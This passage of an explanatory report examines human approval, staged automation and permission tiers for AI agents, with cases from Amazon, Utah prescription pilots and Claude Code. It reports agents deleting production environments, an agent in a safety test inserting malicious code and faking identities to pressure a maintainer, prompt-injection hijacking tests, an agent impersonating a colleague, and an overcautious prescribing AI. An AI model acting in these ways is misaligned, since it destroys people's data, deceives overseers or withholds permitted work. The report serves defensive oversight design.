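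Grigorev also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud, and notes that anyone can still disable it from the command line. That extra step should stop a careless person, but an agent trying to finish a clean-up may disable the protection as just another step in the task. The protection is therefore an outside block only if the agent's credentials don't allow the agent to switch it off.

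### What approval adds to narrower access and backups

The earlier cost test is a way to compare these safeguards. The expected loss per action is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Narrower access lowers the probability of a bad action (*p*), backups lower the loss (*L*), and a good approver raises the catch rate (*d*).

Suppose again that one action in a thousand is bad and would cost $5 million. Suppose also that access limits would prevent 90% of the bad actions, and that a tested backup would cut the loss to $100,000.

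| Safeguards | Expected loss per action | Further saving from an approver who stops half of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Access limits | $500 | $250 |
| Backup | $100 | $50 |
| Access limits and backup | $10 | $5 |

A $35 review is clearly worth paying for when there are no other safeguards, or only access limits. It is barely worth the cost when there is only a backup, and not worth it when there are both access limits and a backup. An organisation that adds an approval step first may therefore pay for reviews it would not have needed after fixing its access keys and backups.

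The figures for access limits and backups are assumptions, and neither measure covers every action. Backups cannot undo an injury or a leak, and access limits cannot block every dangerous action, because companies sometimes have to delete old databases and some employees need permission to do it. Sign-off is most useful for these remaining actions, which should be few enough for an approver to read each request properly.

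### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced a sign-off rule after several outages in its online shop. Amazon disputes the cause of the outages and the existence of the rule.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* cites a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (wide reach) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. During one outage, customers could not complete purchases or see prices for nearly six hours. According to the newspaper, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) repeats the newspaper's claim that someone deleted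 the reference to generative AI before the meeting, and cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have. The company said reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools were false. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

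Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the internal documents. According to NDTV, Business Insider also reported that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers need two reviews before they change certain critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the number of systems at roughly 335, including those for ordering and payments. If the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI, it would be consistent with Amazon's denial and would not confirm the rule that the Financial Times described.

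One reported rule would require senior engineers to approve every AI-assisted change. They have the skill and authority to refuse a change, but they would have to read trivial edits as well as dangerous ones, and could soon run out of time, especially since AI tools help engineers produce more code. Under the other rule, which is based on the importance of the system, reviewers would get fewer changes, and the ones most likely to do serious harm.

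If Amazon's account is right, the engineer lacked reliable independent information. A second reviewer who checked the advice against the same outdated wiki would have approved the same mistake. Correcting the wiki and limiting how far one engineer's change can spread would have helped more than requiring a second approval.

The Financial Times and Amazon had already disagreed about an incident in Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that a tool for tracking customers' costs was disrupted for 13 hours after engineers let an AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Both explanations can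 be true, since the agent could make the change only because its permissions allowed it.

In that case, Amazon confirms it added an approval step, "mandatory peer review for production access", but The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. If the permissions were too broad, narrowing them would remove the cause, whereas a peer reviewer can only try to catch each misuse.

### A maintainer who refused

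Human refusal has also worked against an agent that was trying to get approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused the change.

The project met most of the five conditions. The agent could not add the code itself, and the code would have stayed out if the maintainer had never replied. The maintainer could read the exact change and had the authority to reject it. The agent tried to undermine the condition of independent information by creating fake identities to press for approval. An approver who treated those accounts as second opinions would have counted the agent's view several times. A member of the public did check independently, by opening the suspicious code in an isolated environment.

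Like Petrov's decision, this is a single success and doesn't show how often people catch such problems. AISI warns that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

### Measuring whether approvers really review

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that an organisation should be able to claim human approval only if its approval logs show that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. It is not enough for the software to ask for approval. If people approve by reflex, the paper reclassifies the system at a higher tier of autonomy, in which the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. The organisation then has to justify the system's safety without counting the approvals.

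The paper suggests several measures, each of which can mislead if an organisation relies on it alone.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to decision | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the request | A slow approver may have been at lunch |
| Edit rate | Whether approvers engage with the details | They may correct the wording and miss the danger |
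| Refusal rate | Whether approvers ever refuse | A good system gives them little to refuse |
| Planted requests that they should refuse | The catch rate | The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

The time an approver takes is most useful as evidence that they did not read the request. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word request takes 30 seconds to read, so someone who approves it after three seconds cannot have read it all. An approver who spends the same four seconds on a $20 refund and a $20,000 refund is probably not weighing the consequences of either.

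Managers should not set a target for refusals, because clerks told to refuse 5% of requests could comply by rejecting harmless ones at random.

Planted requests give the most direct evidence of whether an approver catches errors, because the organisation knows the right answer. The paper describes materially wrong proposals that the organisation occasionally inserts and intercepts before they take effect. For example, a payments team could send its approver a refund addressed to the wrong customer, then discard the refund even if the approver accepts it.

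Measuring an approver's catch rate reliably takes time. Suppose an approver handles 200 requests a day and one in fifty is a test, which gives four tests a day, or 20 in a working week. If the approver catches 16 of the 20, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. After four weeks at the same rate, with 64 catches in 80 tests, the interval narrows to about 70% to 88%. The organisation should spread the tests across the whole day, since the 1,053 testers of coding agents caught fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions.

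Testing probably also makes approvers more alert, because they see errors more often. If one real request in a thousand is bad and one in fifty is a test, the approver sees about twenty planted errors for every real one. The added alertness is a benefit, but the catch rate may fall if the tests stop. The measured rate also applies only to the kinds of error that the organisation plants. Past incidents are a good source of harder tests, such as a deletion request that identifies a live database only by its code.

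Approvers should learn the result of each test soon afterwards, because they otherwise rarely find out whether they were right. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at identifying them later. If an organisation punishes every miss, its approvers have a reason to refuse anything unfamiliar, so it should also count the good requests they refuse.

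An organisation can test the block and the default with a script, without involving an approver. The script attempts a harmless version of the action without approval, then submits a request that nobody answers. The action should fail both times. In the financial-services paper, a claim about safeguards fails if a control appears in the documents but not in the running system. The paper also treats new models, added tools and wider credentials as changes that can invalidate earlier evidence, so the organisation should repeat these tests after each such change.

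## Handing over routine decisions in stages

No organisation's reviewers have the time and attention to sign off carefully on every automated action. To keep them alert for the most serious actions, the organisation has to stop asking them about most of the others. Staged automation does this by moving one class of action at a time from requiring human approval to running without it, as evidence accumulates. A person still signs off on each of these changes, with time to study the record first.

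Each class of decisions needs a narrow definition, so that success in one case is evidence about the next. "Refunds of up to $50, to the card that paid for the order" is narrow enough to test. "Refunds" is too broad, because software that handles $20 refunds well may mishandle a $20,000 one.

### From advice to independent operation

An online shop could hand over these small refunds in five stages.

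| Stage | What happens | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The software recommends; a clerk decides and pays | How often the software agrees with clerks |
| Approval | The software pays only if a clerk approves | How often clerks object |
| Full review | The software pays; a clerk checks every refund afterwards | How often clerks object, and what real mistakes lead to |
| Sampled review | The software pays; a clerk checks some refunds | Whether performance is getting worse |
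| Independent operation | The software pays within operating limits | Only what complaints, alarms and audits reveal |

The biggest step is from approval to full review, because mistakes then take effect before anyone sees them. This step is safe only if people can find and undo a mistake before it does serious harm, or if the organisation can bear the loss. The shop may never recover a wrong refund, but it can afford to lose $50. A hospital could not rely on daily review for a drug that can injure a patient within an hour. Mission-critical actions, where a mistake could do severe harm that nobody could undo in time, should therefore normally stay at the approval stage.

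The advice stage can provide the best evidence, though managers may be tempted to skip it because it saves no work. Clerks who see the software's answer first may agree with it out of automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. The shop could then compare two separate judgements of the same request.

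### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives ***p* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table shows how many clean cases an organisation needs and how long it would wait for them.

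| Tolerated failure rate | Clean cases needed | At 200 cases a day | At 5 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days | 60 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 600 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 41 years | 600,000 years |

The shop can collect 3,000 small refunds in about two weeks. A company that deletes an old production database five times a year will never collect enough deletions to judge the software's reliability, and deletions are where it would want the lowest failure rate. This is a reason to keep people in charge of rare, serious actions even if the software has never made a mistake.

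One failure in the *n* cases raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. To support a rate of 1 in 1,000, the shop would need about 4,700 cases in total instead of 3,000.

The formula also holds only if someone notices every failure. If the only check is a reviewer with catch rate *d*, then *n* approvals without an objection count as only *n·d* properly checked cases, and the bound becomes 3/(*n·d*). The testers who approved a coding agent's commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. At that rate, 3,000 approvals without an objection count as 408 properly checked cases and support a bound of only about 1 in 136. The organisation would need about 22,000 such approvals to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

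Customers will probably complain if a refund is too small, but they may keep quiet if it is too large. The shop could find overpayments that neither clerks nor customers report by reconciling its payments with its orders.

By the same arithmetic, in the earlier example of a $5 million decision, a $35 review by someone who caught half of all bad actions was worth its cost if more than about one action in 71,000 was bad. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 214,000 cases known to contain no bad actions, or about 430,000 approvals without a rejection by the same reviewer, who would miss half of the bad actions.

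#### When a thousand cases are not a thousand trials

Repeating one easy case a thousand times provides little more evidence than doing it once. Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack Anthropic's coding agent with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded with the automated checker on. The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if repeating a scenario adds almost no evidence, since the effective number of trials is then 72.

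Even that bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Similarly, 3,000 refunds from a quiet month may be weak evidence about the week after a big sale. Simulations can cover cases missing from real work, including rare ones, but only if somebody thought to include them.

Sampled review is meant to detect a decline in accuracy, so the organisation should calculate how likely a given sample is to do that. Suppose a shop's software handles 1,000 refunds a month and starts getting 1% of them wrong, while a clerk checks 10%. A clerk who never misses an error has about a 63% chance of finding at least one in the first month. For a clerk who catches half of the errors, the chance is about 39%. The shop might make about ten mistakes a month for several months before anyone finds one. That may be acceptable for small refunds, but where it isn't, the organisation should check a larger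 sample or keep reviewing every case.

### Moving up, moving back and starting again

An organisation should settle four things before it starts counting cases towards a move:

- the failure rate it will tolerate, and the number of clean cases this requires
- the hard stops, meaning cases that the software must always refuse or pass to a person
- the operating limits for the next stage, and the outside control that will enforce them
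- who will decide on the move, preferably someone who gains nothing by saying yes

Fixing the number of test decisions in advance prevents a manager from ending the test during a lucky run. A missed hard stop should block the move to the next stage even if the average result is good, because it shows that the software can act outside the class of action being tested.

Moving back to an earlier stage should be much quicker than moving up to the next. After a serious mistake, the whole class of decisions should return to human approval before the investigation begins, because a few days of needless approval would only waste time, while a second serious mistake may do far more harm. Weaker signals, such as a rise in complaints or disagreements, can trigger a return from sampled review to full review.

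Returning to human approval requires enough available staff. At five minutes each, the shop's 200 refunds a day would take clerks almost 17 hours a day to review, and the shop would have to find that time at short notice. If it has nobody to review them, it has to stop issuing automated refunds until it finds someone. A plan for moving back should therefore name the people who will do the reviews.

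The count has to restart when the software or its surroundings change enough that the old record no longer describes them. The clearest cases are a new model, new tools, wider access, and a new group of customers. Changes in incoming data are harder to see. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies of how organisations monitor and govern AI in use, warns that these changes can make a model worse while ordinary measures such as processor and memory use look normal. Many of the reviewed studies propose controls but fewer test them in realistic operations, so the evidence that such monitoring works is limited.

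Even a change that improves the software can introduce new failures. Anthropic describes strengthening the automated checker after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Someone relying on the old version's record would not have expected these new misses.

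A full restart may be impractical when suppliers release new models every few months. The shop can shorten it by running the new version on stored requests and examining every case where its answer differs from the old version's. It could then return to approval or full review for fewer live cases. However, testing on stored requests won't reveal mistakes on kinds of request they don't include.

### Prescriptions in Utah

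Utah is using stages like these for medical prescriptions. Nolla Health's app may prescribe acne treatments to adults in the state without a doctor's visit, under a one-year pilot that ends on 5 October 2027. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

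The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a somewhat different schedule, in which two independent physicians approve each early prescription, the later reviews are weekly instead of daily, and the samples are monthly and cover at least 10% of cases. The difference affects how long a patient might use the wrong treatment before anyone checks it.

Besides a set number of patients, the office requires physicians to agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases before a company can advance. The AI must also not have missed any hard stops, which include patients under 18, severe acne and pregnancy. If a patient is severely harmed, the company must report it within 24 hours, and the system immediately returns to physician approval of every prescription.

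The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all parties, including the state's licensing division, for any change to the safety protocol. The state treats the agreement as a temporary adjustment of its rules, not as an endorsement of the product.

By the 3/*n* rule, 100 prescriptions without a harmful mistake would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%. The agreement threshold is looser, since five disagreements in 100 cases are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, but that figure does not show how serious the disagreements were.

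The main reason to accept so few cases is that the AI can do little harm within its limits. It can choose only among preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and cannot prescribe pills such as isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The wrong cream usually causes irritation that ends when the patient stops using it. If the state let the same AI prescribe heart medicines, 500 clean cases would be far too few. The Utah office is likewise less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

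Answerability weakens as the pilot advances. Every prescription goes out under the licence of a named physician, and the company cannot disclaim liability for medical harm. But once physicians review only a sample, a physician may never see most of the prescriptions issued in their name. They could still reasonably answer for the rules the AI follows if they understood those rules and had the power to change them. If not, they would be in the same position as the clerk whose name is on a payment they could not properly check.

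#### Counting renewals

Utah's older pilots, which cover renewals of existing prescriptions, show why it matters whether an organisation counts decisions in total or by group. One company, Doctronic, can renew 191 common drugs. Originally, it could seek to leave the approval stage after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one per drug on average. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications. Even 250 renewals without an error would support an upper bound of only about 1.2% on a group's error rate, but each group is now judged on its own evidence. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

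According to the Utah Department of Commerce, another company, Legion Health, must meet rising thresholds. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They then review the next 1,000 requests retrospectively and must agree in more than 99%, which allows at most nine. The pilot moves to monthly random samples only after it meets both thresholds.

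Requiring perfect agreement would be unrealistic, because physicians also disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months, when a physician still had to approve every renewal. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

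The 97% figure is generous because a mistake that one physician noticed and the other missed would still count as appropriate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The State of Utah makes a fairer comparison in its slides on the early data, where it reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This agreement doesn't rule out errors that both the AI and the clinicians tend to make.

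The severity of each disagreement is more informative than the disagreement rate. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, after about three months, Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

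The AI declined 28% of renewals, and physicians considered 31% of its clinical referrals overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients who run out of medicine, but it would also change the behaviour physicians had been checking. The system would be approving cases it had previously declined as doubtful, so the count of physician checks should start again for those cases.

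In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, which it said it had learned of only after launch. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the AI had to show consistent safety before this would change. The reply addresses the danger to current patients, but not the board's complaint that it wasn't consulted. Officials and the board later set up a joint working group, which gives the board a chance to object before a pilot starts.

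### Permission tiers in Claude Code

Utah gives an AI more authority as its record grows. Claude Code instead sorts actions mainly by the damage they could do. In its automatic mode, Anthropic uses three tiers:

- **No check:** the agent can read files, search text and do other things that change nothing. Users can add narrow permissions of their own, such as running a program that tidies the layout of code.
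- **No check inside the project:** the agent can edit the project's files, because version control lets people review and reverse the edits.
- **Automated check:** a separate AI model judges everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The tiers depend on how easily an action can be undone and how much it could affect. A person doesn't need to approve an edit that anyone can undo, but a command needs more scrutiny because it could affect the whole company. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to go back to asking a person for approval. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends. Even with these tiers, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

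Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, moved its engineers away from manual approval in steps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how the engineer Kai Zhou built a prototype because colleagues disliked approving every prompt, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip approval. The prototype used a small AI model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through the messaging service Slack. Zhou later replaced it with Claude Code's automatic mode, and agents at Nuro can now run experiments overnight. Nuro's engineers have blocked the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and Zhou still approves actions by hand when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf.

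At Gusto, a business-software company, the cloud engineer Chad Kunsman divides his work in a similar way. He lets the agent investigate devices and search logs automatically, but checks each action himself when it works on live infrastructure through Terraform or Amazon's cloud. Grigorev's agent was using the same tools when it deleted his database.

Both cases show that engineers can automate routine work while leaving the most serious actions to people, but they don't show how safe the result is. Both come from Anthropic's publicity, which is unlikely to feature a customer that had a serious accident. Vorwerck gives no failure rates and doesn't mention either company requiring a fixed number of clean cases before it relaxed approval.

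### Losing the skill to step in

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job can make people worse at the part they keep. An operator who controls a plant every day learns how it responds. Once a machine controls the plant, the operator mostly watches and takes over only when something unusual goes wrong. By then, the operator may be out of practice, and the situation is harder than the ones they used to handle.

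A serious objection to staged automation is that people lose practice when it removes the routine cases and leaves them the hard ones. A doctor who no longer renews ordinary prescriptions may become slower to notice a dangerous one. If the AI then fails and people must approve every case again, the reviewers will be less capable than those who approved the first hundred cases.

Some evidence from medicine supports the concern. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to point out growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so inexperience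 does not explain the decline. But the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reviewing an agent's work involves less searching for evidence and less independent reasoning than doing the work, so reviewers gradually lose the abilities that good review requires. Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could reinforce itself through training. Developers often train models on human feedback, and if they treat every approval as a success, the agent may learn from tired reviewers' approvals to write confident, simple requests that people approve without much thought.

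Such a loop would also make the evidence for moving to the next stage unreliable. As reviewers got worse at catching errors, they would agree with the agent more often, and a manager could take this as proof that the agent was ready for more authority. An organisation should therefore not rely on the agreement rate unless it also measures what share of the agent's errors the reviewers catch.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt. They argue a position and report no new experiment, and some of their evidence is people's own accounts of losing focus.

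#### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so simulator training has to teach general ways to diagnose faults. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend regular work without AI, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors. A reviewer who misses a planted error would get a rest, a different task or more training.

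The shop could apply this by sending a random 5% of its small refunds to clerks, who would decide them without seeing the software's answer. At 200 refunds a day, that means ten decisions, or about 50 minutes of work. The clerks would stay in practice, and the shop could keep comparing their decisions with the software's. But ordinary refunds wouldn't prepare the clerks for a large fraud, so they would also need to practice on difficult past cases.

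The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. The colonoscopy study didn't test whether regular unaided examinations would have preserved the doctors' skill. Planted errors can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but a reviewer who catches most of them may still be unable to run the operation by hand. An organisation can test that ability directly by switching the automation off for an hour at a quiet time, with the software ready to resume.

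Monitoring reviewers also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the records to judge people's performance. Reviewers who know that someone is timing them may then leave a request open longer without reading it more carefully.

### Permissions that spread by themselves

Staged automation requires someone to decide that a class of action is ready to be automated, but people often give software more authority because they are tired of its prompts. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had rules that approve some commands in advance, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. In all, 62% of users had either skipped all permission prompts or told the agent not to prompt them again about commands.

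Only 5% of the active users had allowed every command, but another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python. This is practically the same permission, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A user who is tired of approving a harmless test script can therefore hand over every class of action at once, without any evidence about most of them.

Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the user's broadest permission rules, so the checker still reviews the commands those rules would have let through. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore will never be complete. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves automatic mode. The checker is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

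There is little direct evidence on whether these measures stop the drift. The June figures date from before automatic mode became the default, so they don't measure its effect on the use of blanket permissions. Gusto's engineers had been moving towards skipping checks altogether because of the constant prompts. After they adopted automatic mode, the checker blocked something in about 10% of sessions, so it was at least examining actions that would otherwise have gone unchecked.

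Organisations can also give every permission an owner, a narrow scope and an expiry date. For example, an engineer could allow one named script to run for 30 days instead of allowing all Python programs forever. When the permission expired, its owner would have to review what the script had done before renewing it. Too many renewals would cause approval fatigue again, so short expiry dates make sense only for permissions that could allow serious damage.

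### Small steps that add up

Approving each type of action separately can miss harm that comes from combining them. Suppose the shop has shown that each type of step its agent takes fails less than once in 1,000 times. Even at a rate of exactly one in 1,000, about 5% of 50-step tasks would contain at least one failure. The shop should therefore track failures per task as well as per step.

The steps can also cause harm together when none looks serious alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. It never finished the task, and the account was left under the wrong name. Someone who saw only the message,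 a polite question addressed to Alex, would have had no reason to refuse it.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In the typical run, the original mistake occurred less than a fifth of the way through, long before the failure was visible. In 72% of the runs, some evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These figures do not show how often agents fail, because the study included only failures. An AI model did the analysis, though the researchers could compare its results with human labels for most of the runs.

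The findings favour checks during a task over one approval at the start. Wang and colleagues judged that three measures could have addressed most of the failures: an independent judge that reads the unused evidence, a fixed statement of what the task allows, and regular comparison of the agent's beliefs with the real state of its surroundings. They inferred this from records of past runs and did not test whether agents succeeded with the measures in place. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the failure came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

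Anthropic applies a related rule to commands. Its checker treats commands joined together as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the checker evaluates what the program does. This stops an agent from hiding a deletion inside a harmless-looking script. The rule is less useful when the steps are hours apart or several agents share the work.

Limits on totals can cover those cases even if nobody recognises the pattern. In the earlier example, a purchasing agent could place orders of up to 50,000 rupees, and a hidden instruction led it to overpay the same supplier forty times. If the company had also required approval once orders from one supplier reached 500,000 rupees in a month, the agent would have had to stop after ten orders, and the overpayment would have been about 83,000 rupees instead of 333,000. The approver would have needed to see all ten orders alongside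 other suppliers' prices, because the eleventh order on its own would have looked as ordinary as the first.
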